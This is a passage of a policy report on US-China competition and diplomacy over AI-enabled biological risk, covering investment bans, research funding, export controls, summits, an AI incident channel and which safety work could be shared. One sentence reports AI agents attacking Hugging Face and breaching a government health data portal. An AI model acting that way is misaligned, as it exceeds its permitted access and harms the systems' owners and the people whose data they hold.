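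The proposal leaves out licensing, in which an American company pays for the rights to a drug that a Chinese company discovered. The omission is large because Chinese companies' licensing deals were worth about $136 billion worldwide in 2025. Liu (2026) reported in *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* that deal-makers at drug companies could feel some relief. The Biotech Investment National Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would subject licensing deals to Treasury review.

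### The end of research funding

Executive Order 14292, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (May 2025), deals more directly with dangerous biology. It instructed agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern (e.g., China)" and in other countries with inadequate oversight. It also ended funding for other life-science research in those countries if the work could reasonably threaten public health or national security. Recipients of federal life-science grants must certify that they do not take part in such research abroad. If they violate the order, researchers or their whole institutions can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

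The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal money for any life-science research in a country of concern, or by a listed institution or person elsewhere outside the United States, whether or not the work is dangerous. A diabetes study in Shanghai would lose its funding, as would a bird flu study. The government gave itself 120 days to draw up the list. Purely computational work, including the use of AI to design new biological agents, remains eligible unless a listed entity is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy creates a group to monitor AI in biology but does not call for a ban on using AI in hazardous projects. The policy therefore restricts where research happens much more tightly than it restricts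 the design work that AI is making easier.

Supporters of competition can point to a failure of cooperation. According to The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad*, the Wuhan Institute of Virology received American money but refused to cooperate with its American partner after the pandemic. Investigators could not recover records that might have helped establish where the virus came from. A funder has good reason to withdraw its money if it cannot see what it has paid for.

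But Chinese research can continue under the ban, because China can easily replace the American money it loses. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, gave all foreign collaborators about $400 million in the year to September 2024, out of nearly $35 billion in grants, and China's share was only part of that. The United States also loses whatever access the grants brought.

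The wider crackdown on foreign grants has affected many researchers who have nothing to do with China. The NIH awarded an average of 2,040 grants a year with a foreign component from 2022 to 2024, and 38% fewer in the next two years. The American Society for Microbiology has a related complaint about the limits on gain-of-function work at home. It said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research" that helps detect and treat disease. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* raised a similar objection to the original order. The government says that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medicines and vaccines, and that an independent body can approve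 borderline projects, normally within 90 days.

### Controls on data, chips and machines

Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has barred Americans from transactions that would give China, Russia or four other countries bulk human genetic and related data. The threshold for bulk data is as low as 100 Americans. For ordinary health records it is 10,000, and companies may still make transactions above that threshold if they follow security rules. Removing names does not exempt the data, because modern techniques can often identify the people it describes. A separate 2024 law stops data brokers from selling even one American's genetic data to a foreign adversary.

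These rules protect privacy and could make it harder to study how a population differs genetically, which matters to anyone who fears a weapon aimed at one ethnic group. They do much less about an engineered pandemic, because a model that designs viruses learns from viral sequences, not human genomes. The Belfer Center describes three large public databases, run from the United States, Europe and Japan, that hold viral sequences and details such as the host species. At Livermore, several participants argued that good experimental data would stay scarce even as AI models spread widely. If they are right, the data most worth guarding are unpublished measurements of the effects of changes to a pathogen, and the Justice Department's rule on human data does not cover them.

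The United States has used export controls to limit sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has both tightened and loosened the rules over that time. These controls affect biological design tools less than chatbots, but the Treasury's investment rules cover some of those tools by banning American investment in Chinese AI systems trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10^24 operations.

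The Commerce Department also keeps a list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. In December 2021 it added China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes to the list. In January 2025 the department began to require export licences for some advanced laboratory machines, including certain cell sorters and mass spectrometers, which can produce the large datasets that improve biological AI models. The Belfer Center proposes adding domestic controls, under which buyers of sensitive equipment would need approval before purchase and the government would track each machine when it changed hands. These would be better aimed at terrorists than export controls are, because a small group inside the United States can buy equipment there without an export licence.

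China has its own restrictions. Its 2019 regulations on human genetic resources forbid foreign organisations from collecting Chinese genetic samples or sending them abroad themselves, so foreign researchers need a Chinese partner. In March 2025, during a broader tariff dispute, China's commerce ministry barred the American company Illumina from exporting gene sequencers to China. Chinese state media portray the American lists as an abuse of power, as in China Daily's *Washington weaponizing blacklist by targeting biotech* (2026). But both governments now regard their citizens' DNA as a strategic asset, and each can cite the other's rules to justify its own.

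The Commission wanted the United States to invest in its own biotechnology as well as restrict its rivals. Its 2025 report recommended spending at least $15 billion over five years, creating a national office to coordinate biotechnology policy, improving the biological data available to American researchers, and working more with allies. Congress has adopted some of these recommendations. Besides enacting the BIOSECURE Act, the defence law created a Biotechnology Management Office in the Pentagon and authorised support for factories that make biological products for defence. Participants at Livermore welcomed the Commission's influence but noted that the government had carried out few of its recommendations.

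### Deterrence by denial

A state can deter an attacker by threatening retaliation, which is called deterrence by punishment, or by trying to persuade the attacker that the attack won't work, which is called deterrence by denial. For biological weapons, denial means finding an outbreak early, working out what caused it, and treating or vaccinating people before it spreads far. Identifying the attacker supports punishment more than denial, but it relies on many of the same samples and laboratories as denial does.

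Suppose, for illustration, that a government values a successful covert attack at 100 and gives it a 60% chance of success. Mounting the attack uses resources worth 10, and there is a 20% chance that the victim will identify the attacker and inflict a loss of 200. The attacker's expected gain is 60 − 10 − 40, or 10, so it attacks. If faster detection and vaccines cut the chance of success to 40%, the expected gain falls to −10. Raising the chance of identification to 30% instead also reduces it to −10.

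The two improvements are not equally useful in other cases. An apocalyptic group that doesn't fear punishment would attack in any of these situations, but better detection and vaccines would make it fail more often. They would also limit a natural outbreak or a laboratory leak, neither of which can be deterred, so deterrence by denial is worthwhile even if American fears about China are wrong.

Detection starts with sampling. American companies working with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) test for more than 30 pathogens at four international airports. Monitoring wastewater and air can reveal an infection before many patients reach a hospital. Most tests look for known organisms, so they could miss an unfamiliar one designed with the help of AI. Metagenomic sequencing avoids this problem by reading all the genetic material in a sample, and the Belfer Center wants the government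 to standardise it and approve it for diagnosing patients.

Participants at Livermore thought AI could find signs of engineering in a genome, such as an inserted sequence, and speed up the search for a treatment. But attackers start with an advantage, because a pathogen copies itself while a vaccine has to reach people one at a time. Many Americans also distrust vaccines, and a vaccine that half the country refused would do little to deter an attacker.

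Buchanan and colleagues report that the technologies for a strong defence are now largely available, but the United States has not joined them into a working system. Officials often do not know how to use surveillance data or who should act on them. Funding arrives after a disaster and shrinks as people forget it. Recent policy has gone in the wrong direction, as the government has stood down several biosecurity institutions, including the White House office that coordinated them, and has left the World Health Organization. Washington has been much quicker to restrict Chinese companies than to build the defences that would help in any outbreak.

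### Working with allies

In a coordinated competitive response, a country and its allies work together to out-build, deter or exclude a rival. The oldest such arrangement in biology is the Australia Group, an informal club of more than 40 governments that has coordinated export controls on chemical and biological materials and equipment since 1985. China is not a member. In 2024 the United States, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea also began discussing how to make their medicine supplies less dependent on a few sources.

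Most other ideas are still proposals. Sobolik wants the CDC to extend its airport testing and work with European and Asian governments on wider monitoring, because he does not trust the World Health Organization to give timely warnings. The Belfer Center wants the United States to set its own rules for AI models first, then spread them through treaties and shared technical standards. This order would give Washington something concrete to offer, but allies would have to accept rules they did not help write.

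American restrictions are less effective without allied support. The COINS Act binds American investors, so a European or Gulf fund could buy a stake that an American fund had to refuse. The German company Bayer expanded in Shanghai in 2024. Allied companies can also gain from American policy, and manufacturers in Europe, South Korea, Japan and India are already expanding to take work that might leave China, but they have less reason to want controls that would lose them Chinese customers. Alliances also cannot close a gap in early warning, because an outbreak that starts in China will show up first in Chinese hospitals.

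### Do the restrictions make anyone safer?

Much of the programme seems designed to win business. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said the Treasury's proposed investment ban would help ensure that Americans' medicines are "researched, developed, and made in America" (Select Committee on the CCP, *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains*, 2026). The Treasury cited the spread of biological weapons as one reason for the ban, but the proposed scope covers much of modern medicine, including vaccines, blood products, gene therapies and antibodies.

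These broad rules are easier to defend as a way to reduce China's leverage than as a way to slow a weapons programme. The United States would be safer in a crisis if it could make its own antibiotics, even if the number of dangerous laboratories in the world stayed the same. Defenders can also argue that the breadth is deliberate, because slowing China's pharmaceutical industry would slow any future weapons programme. This is true in principle, but the industry is already large and has generous state support, and losing some American investment would not remove a capability that China has had for years.

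The restrictions might even send work to less careful suppliers. According to Mondaq's *BIOSECURE And The Shift To Secure Biotech Supply Chains*, officials applying the BIOSECURE Act will look at a company's ties to foreign adversaries, its access to sensitive data and its control of critical capacity. None of these criteria concerns whether the company checks who is ordering dangerous DNA. A Chinese supplier with excellent screening could be listed while a careless one in another country kept its federal customers. The bans have not begun, so nobody can yet say whether this will happen. But replacement capacity is already tight, and buyers in a hurry may be less careful about which supplier they choose. In a 2026 survey, 49% of respondents had trouble finding a contract manufacturer with space for growing mammalian cells, up from 39% two years earlier.

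This problem has a fairly simple remedy. The Belfer Center recommends mandatory screening of all orders for synthetic DNA and RNA longer than 50 units, including private ones, with checks on the customer. The government could apply that requirement to everyone who sells to Americans, wherever they are based. This would reduce biological risk more directly than a list of Chinese companies, and it would not depend on any judgement about the Chinese government.

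Heavy rules could also weaken the lead they are meant to protect. Participants at Livermore warned that large companies can afford to comply but start-ups may not survive the cost, and that investment and talent could then move abroad. They wanted incentives for secure practices instead of punitive rules. Advocates of restrictions would answer that leaving start-ups dependent on cheap Chinese services only postpones the damage.

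The hardest objection is that China could see American defences as a threat. To develop a vaccine against a new weapon, scientists may have to study the weapon. The American policy of July 2026 bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research, but it lets officials request a faster review of borderline projects that are "critical to national security" and keeps sensitive details out of the public reports. A Chinese analyst could reasonably wonder what those projects are. Vaccines can also look threatening, because a country that has protected its own people can release a disease with less fear of the consequences. Sobolik fears this of China, and China could fear the same of the United States, which has the stronger record in mRNA vaccines and says it wants to stay ahead.

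American officials cannot remove this suspicion, but they can reduce it by their choice of defences. Wastewater monitors, airport tests, spare hospital beds and stocks of masks are of almost no use to an attacker. Vaccine factories are more ambiguous, though a public commitment to share their products in a pandemic would make them look less like preparation for an attack. Secret work on modified pathogens is the most alarming, and if the American government wants to deter China without frightening it, it should do only as much of that work as its defences need.

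## What have the two countries discussed and agreed?

The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI at a formal meeting in Geneva, during trade talks in New York and at three summits in 2026. They have made no binding agreement on AI-enabled biological risk, and public accounts of the talks hardly mentioned biology until September 2026. Experts from the two countries have been much more specific about biology in unofficial meetings, which diplomats call Track II talks (official ones are Track I).

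### Geneva, Lima and the science agreement

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first formal talks on AI. Each side explained how it saw the risks. The Americans also objected to China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese to American restrictions on technology. They issued no joint statement, and neither government's summary of the meeting mentioned biology.

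The main result came six months later, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The AI Safety in China newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* presents this as a product of the Geneva talks. The statement was political, with no inspections or penalty for breaking it, and it did not cover biological weapons.

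Biden and Xi could fairly easily promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, because neither wanted to leave it to a machine. A similar promise would be hard to make in biology. Only a few people in each government can order a nuclear launch, so they can keep the promise themselves. Biological misuse could begin with almost any user of an AI model, so presidents who promised to prevent it would have to rely mostly on companies and laboratories.

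Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing, still wants to build on the nuclear statement. He would extend it to Britain, France and Russia. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, so he would add detailed rules on how armed forces may use it. He also wants the United States and China to cooperate on non-military dangers, including terrorists' misuse of AI.

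In December 2024 the two governments renewed their formal 1979 agreement on science and technology for five years. It mostly sets the terms on which scientists may work together and does not oblige either government to fund a project. The renewed version is narrower. It covers only basic research, adds rules on researchers' safety and data sharing, and excludes critical and emerging technologies, which in American usage include AI and biotechnology. Basic biology is still allowed, but the American policy of July 2026 on life-science research withdrew federal money from such work in China, so the US government could now fund little biology under the agreement.

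### The Beijing and Washington summits

The two governments held no further formal talks on AI risks until 2026. President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May that year. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no details of the subjects. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the talks would be "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had suggested before the summit that the two countries engage in a "race to the top" on safety.

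Bessent's aim is relevant to biological risk because a terrorist group might want a powerful model's help with a pathogen. But it could also greatly disadvantage China, since the surest way to keep open-weight models from non-state actors is to stop publishing them, and most of the leading ones are Chinese. Beijing might reasonably wonder whether a proposal about terrorism was also meant to restrain its AI industry.

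Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18, on 20 September, when he and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. The meeting was mainly about trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a short report from the state news agency Xinhua, ends with a single sentence saying that the teams also discussed AI. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides considered a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls this the countries' first AI dialogue. It was the first in the Trump administration's new series, but the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva.

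Xi made a state visit to Washington a few days later, and the two presidents approved the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the White House also announced they would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Chinese officials still call the talks an AI dialogue.

InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek account of the White House announcement, describes a US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel to help calm serious incidents. The announcement set a November deadline for the next exchange of views but no date for opening the channel. It did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

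Bessent said that future talks could cover how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control, and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. No American official had publicly come so close to putting biology on the agenda before, but the two countries had not agreed to discuss it. The Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, welcomed the dialogue in general terms and emphasised that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI.

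A Chinese commentary from October, Qianlong's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), came a little closer to the American position by arguing that regular talks would help the two countries prevent malicious misuse of AI. It listed misuse alongside disinformation, loss of privacy and biased algorithms, but did not mention biological weapons. It also criticised technological and trade barriers, which suggests that Chinese commentators expect cooperation on safety to come with better access to technology.

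### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent described the American plans more fully on 10 November, in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. Sharing testing methods could help in biology, where American and Chinese developers still measure danger differently. But Bessent also warned against illusions about the countries' differences, and six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

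Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told NBC that day that both leaders favoured at least some minimal limits on AI. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. The next day he told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, a change from his earlier argument that regulation would help China win the race. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. He has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

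Bessent gave a more definite account, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry reported only that the countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out that the ministry did not mention limits on military systems. The presidents may have agreed on a rule that Beijing preferred not to publicise, or Bessent may have presented a general remark as a rule.

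Human control is the one principle that both governments have repeated since 2024, but it offers little protection against biological misuse because it addresses the fear that a machine will act without permission. A terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen, or a government scientist who uses a design tool to improve a weapon, is in full control of the system. The principle would apply to an AI agent that began dangerous biological work unasked, but deliberate misuse by people is a more pressing worry.

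Trump and Xi also met President Putin on the same trip, the first time all three leaders had met. They agreed only to continue discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. Russia is the country Washington most firmly accuses of keeping a biological weapons programme, so leaving biology out was a missed opportunity, though perhaps an unsurprising one.

The exchange promised by November was separate from the leaders' meeting. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, reported that the two governments had confirmed the next round of the AI dialogue for the 27th, eight days after the summit. Their teams had been settling the agenda, participants and topics, partly online. The report describes a plan, so it does not show that the meeting took place or achieved anything, and it does not say whether biology was among the topics.

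UDN also reported that the preparations were going through the two countries' trade and economic talks, with He and Bessent in charge of both. This means that two senior officials with easy access to their presidents are handling AI safety. But it also means that safety is negotiated alongside tariffs, farm purchases and chips, which makes it tempting to trade concessions on one for concessions on another. Sheehan, the Carnegie scholar who favours parallel action on safety, warned against this kind of bargain. The safety talks might also suffer if trade relations got worse. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, although the leaders expect to meet again before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

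### What the unofficial talks produced

The most detailed agreement on biology is unofficial. Jaime Yassif of NTI, the American nonprofit, and Dai Huaicheng, the secretary-general of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, signed it in February 2026. NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) draws on Track II talks between American and Chinese experts. Besides its general appeal for cooperation against terrorists, it makes several specific requests:

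- Countries should pursue mandatory screening of DNA and RNA orders, and of the customers who place them.
- They should invest in technical safeguards that protect AI tools for biology from misuse.
- Experts should jointly write standards for overseeing dual-use research, which governments could then use as a reference.
- Countries should develop national and international rules against mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life.
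- They should continue to train younger biosecurity specialists through exchanges and workshops.

The request on screening is probably the most useful. Many governments and companies already support voluntary screening, but careless suppliers can ignore it. Under the statement's proposal, screening requirements would be "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices", so the United States and China could demonstrate cooperation by each passing its own law, without negotiating a treaty. However, the two laws could differ in which orders they flag and which customers they reject, and buyers could look for gaps between them.

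The two organisations said that mirror organisms "should never be created". Scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise them. This is a clearer limit than anything in the official talks, and it was easier to agree on because nobody has yet made a mirror organism and no industry depends on one. A similar ban on research that laboratories already do would be much more contentious.

NTI and CACDA reached agreement partly by leaving out the hardest subject, either country's suspected weapons work. Their statement is about preventing misuse by non-state actors. This was sensible for experts who wanted a joint text, but the statement would do little to reassure an American official who mainly fears a Chinese military programme. It is also addressed to the "international community" in general, so neither government has to respond to it.

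Other groups have worked on related questions. CISS has held a Track II dialogue on AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since 2019, and scholars on both sides have written essays about misuse by non-state actors. INHR, which arranges international dialogues, and the think tank CNAS have convened a working group on AI and biology. Participants in such talks can discuss awkward possibilities because they do not commit their governments, but they cannot promise that officials will act on what they agree.

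Just before the Beijing summit, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and proposed four narrower steps. The two countries could exchange methods for evaluating AI safety, run joint or parallel exercises, agree on terms and categories of risk, and set up a way to communicate about incidents. She named biosecurity as one field where AI could extend the reach of non-state attackers. By November the two governments had agreed to an incident channel, and Bessent expected an exchange on testing.

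It is hard to know how much influence Xiao had, because hotlines are a familiar idea from the Cold War and American officials could have thought of one for AI without her. NTI and CACDA have had fewer visible results so far. According to InfoCom's description, the terms of the Washington summit included none of the two organizations' requests. Bessent's interest in keeping biological weapons capabilities from non-state actors matches their main concern, but American officials worried about bioterrorism long before the statement.

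### What is the dialogue for?

Some people hope the dialogue will lead each country to accept limits on its AI in return for the other doing the same. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said this is unlikely at present because the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The United States therefore fears that limits would give up its lead, while China fears they would make its position permanent. McGuire thought the limited results of the Washington summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He still saw value in talks that helped each government understand the risks and built some confidence.

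McGuire's argument is stronger for AI in general than for biology. A limit on the size or speed of AI models would directly affect who wins the race, while DNA screening or a filter on questions about weaponising a virus would barely affect it. Mutual constraints on biological misuse might therefore be possible even if he is right about AI in general. The exception is a limit on open-weight models, which would hurt China much more than the United States.

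Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks a likely trigger for an incident notification would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. OpenAI's agents have already attacked Hugging Face, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

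A biological attack made with AI would clearly fall under Sisson's category of deliberate attacks, but the channel might not help much once the attack had begun. Investigators can often find the software behind a cyberattack within days, whereas doctors in an outbreak first see sick people and might take months to learn that anyone had used AI, if they ever did. A government that waited for proof of an "AI incident" before calling would miss the period when a warning was most useful. The countries would do better to report unusual outbreaks through health channels, whatever the suspected cause.

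The incident channel could be more valuable before an attack. Suppose an American company noticed a user in a third country asking for help with a dangerous virus, and then saw the user switch to a Chinese model. A warning to Beijing might let Chinese authorities find the user, but it would also reveal some of what American companies can see and which questions alarm them. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A biological warning would be among the most sensitive messages they could send.

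Several Chinese experts also favour red lines. Sun wants the two countries to agree on which uses of AI in nuclear command are unacceptable. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, lists nuclear red lines as a high-risk subject alongside cyberattacks, early warning and loss of control over autonomous systems, but does not single out biology. Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential foreign policy institute, mention biology, but mainly as an area where loss of control over AI could cause trouble. Of the Chinese experts whom AI Safety in China quoted around the Beijing summit, Xiao came closest to the American concern about terrorists.

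Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University and Sisson have more modest hopes. Bresnick thinks the most realistic goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do at home to reduce them. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November, but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Exchanging views is the easiest way to begin, and it has a particular use in biology, because the two governments need to know whether they mean the same thing by a dangerous model before they can agree on a rule for one. But it would be disappointing if the talks stopped there, because governments can exchange views for years without changing anything.

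Cai supports exchanges on incident reports and methods of testing models, but says that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined by itself. She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. An American proposal to test models for biological danger could easily draw both objections, since American companies designed many of the existing tests and a failed test might become a reason to oppose a Chinese open-weight release. Designing the tests jointly would help with the first objection, but the second would remain because some models may be too dangerous to publish.

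Cai wants the governance of AI to include developing countries, and Guo's emphasis on the United Nations is similar. Biological risk is a good reason to include them, since an attacker could order materials or rent laboratory time in a country that took no part in the talks. Including them also suits Beijing politically, because China can present itself as the defender of countries that Washington has left out. A larger forum would probably move more slowly, so it would be sensible for the two countries to agree on practical measures first and then invite others to adopt them. Cai might object that this is the closed club of technological powers she wants to avoid.

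### Distrust and weak bureaucracies

The United States and China could not yet run the channel they have agreed to create, even if they trusted each other completely. Triolo points out that each would first need a domestic system that required major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and employ technical staff to judge the reports. There is also plenty of distrust, which is the usual explanation for the meagre results of their discussions. Lim and Kok mention American accusations that China has stolen AI technology, and the November chip rules added a Chinese grievance.

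This is harder because authority is divided in both governments, as Asia Society described. Without uniform federal rules, US federal officials might learn of an incident from a newspaper. A Chinese official might hesitate to share bad news with another agency if it could then reach the Americans.

The channel also has a gap in biology, because Bessent and He are both economic officials. The White House's biosecurity office is no longer active, so it is unclear who in Washington would assess a Chinese warning about a suspicious infection. The channel would need a biologist with the authority to alert the right people at any hour, and probably a direct link to the disease control agencies in both countries.

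The Trump administration is also divided over China. KJZZ reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, that Bessent has been more hawkish, and that Trump has acknowledged both views. Chinese officials may find it hard to tell which promises the administration will keep if cabinet members disagree. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Wu Xinbo, an international relations scholar at Fudan University, said after the Shenzhen meeting that working teams on both sides should make sure the presidents' understandings are put into practice. Xi similarly told Trump that the key was concrete action.

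The talks announced in May might have slipped to September because the governments distrusted each other, or because few officials had the time and knowledge to prepare them. The reason will be easier to identify once the channel opens. If both sides have reporting systems and staff but share only trivial incidents, distrust is the main obstacle. If an incident becomes public and the responsible government turns out not to have known about it, the problem is a lack of capacity.

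Capacity is the easier problem to fix, because neither country needs the other's permission. The United States and China could each require AI companies to report serious biological misuse. Each government would then learn about threats it currently misses, even if the two never exchanged warnings.

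## Which scientific work could the two countries share safely?

To find out whether an AI model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen, testers have to ask it about making one, and they need the right answers to score its replies. Anyone who receives the whole test also gets some of the knowledge the testers want to keep from terrorists. Biosecurity specialists call this an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone do harm. American and Chinese scientists therefore cannot simply pool their tests, even if both governments want the same safeguards.

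A test can also help a developer who wants a dangerous model, because the scores show whether the model is improving. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025) add that the methods testers use to draw out a model's best performance can make the model more useful. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built that instruction into their systems.

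Safety research has similar side effects. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The same method can teach a model to respect freedom and equality or to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology. Research into how models work internally, which should make them easier to check, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Those designs would be especially useful to Chinese companies that cannot buy enough advanced chips.

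Governments have shared safety technology with an enemy before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. American officials were more reluctant to help Pakistan, because they feared it would keep its weapons closer to launch if it had better control over them. Sharing biological safety technology could have the same drawback, since a laboratory with better containment might attempt riskier experiments.

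### Which areas leak least?

Bucknall and colleagues describe four dangers in working with a rival on AI safety. The work might advance AI everywhere, including abilities that neither side wants to spread, or it might mainly help the rival catch up. It might reveal secrets about something other than AI, such as weak points in a country's computer networks. It might also let the rival do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

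The table summarizes the paper's discussion of these dangers in several areas of research. Verification mechanisms are technical ways to confirm a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used. Protocols are written procedures and standards, infrastructure means shared computers and software, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Lets the rival do damage |
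|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable if the checks cover only facts both sides know | Possible, especially if inspectors enter data centres | A hidden back door could fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely if they record existing knowledge | Unlikely | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive subjects | Not directly, though a country may bend standards in its own favour |
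| Infrastructure | Possible, because the tools have many uses | Possible, but hard to hide on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | A serious risk, through misuse or tampering |
| Evaluations | Unlikely directly | Possible, through methods that draw out a model's abilities | Likely in fields such as cyber attack | Limited for shared test sets, greater if testers get access to models |

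Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise against trying the harder two. They consider AI safety in general and do not weigh the benefits of each area, so the order could change for biology. Of the four areas, protocols apply best to biology. Verifying how much computing power a developer has used, for example, reveals little about biological design tools, many of which need relatively little of it, and tests of biological knowledge are among the most sensitive evaluations.

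The paper also distinguishes coordination, in which countries pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work on it together. For biology, this distinction may matter more than the choice of area. Two governments reveal much less if they each test models in their own laboratories and then compare conclusions than if they share a laboratory.

In January 2025, RAND thought the United States would be safer avoiding technical cooperation and instead talking about risk management, incident reporting, and red lines, the points at which a model's abilities or behaviour become a serious concern. It also expected Americans to learn about incident reporting from China, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it. Early contact would be useful even without a specific goal, because a history of talks between experts had made it easier to share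 locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, and the lack of one had made it harder with China and Pakistan.

One objection to secrecy is that China's researchers will discover most of the same techniques anyway. RAND replied that a lead of even a few months could be important. That reply is still somewhat persuasive, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones, at least in cyber capabilities. A secret that gave developers a three-month advantage would account for a large part of that lead. But if the technique is a safeguard that would stop a Chinese open-weight model from helping a terrorist, Americans would be safer if Chinese developers had it.

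### What to share first

In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, gathered more than 50 experts with the Future of Life Institute to discuss what could reduce the risk despite the rivalry with China. Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) sets out five options based on the discussion, which the participants did not necessarily endorse:

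- The US government could set up a permanent programme that quickly tests new models for biological uplift.
- Congress could fund longer research on uplift, including real-world studies.
- The government could strengthen synthesis screening.
- AI developers could limit risky biological capabilities to approved users and monitor for unusual activity.
- The government could coordinate its scattered responsibilities for AI and biology.

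Some of these proposals for Americans would work better in China than others. Limiting a capability to approved users is practical for a closed model, but most leading Chinese models are open-weight. Neither country can reorganise the other's bureaucracy. Testing and screening are more promising because each country can do them at home and share the results with the other.

The kinds of work below are listed from most to least attractive, based on weighing the likely reduction in biological risk against what each might reveal. The ratings are rough judgements.

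| Shared work | Benefit | What might leak |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis screening | High, because it applies whichever AI model someone used | Parts of the list of dangerous sequences, and which suppliers are careless |
| Outbreak surveillance | High, whatever caused the outbreak | Embarrassing accidents and gaps in monitoring |
| Evaluation methods without the questions | Moderate | Ways to draw out a model's abilities |
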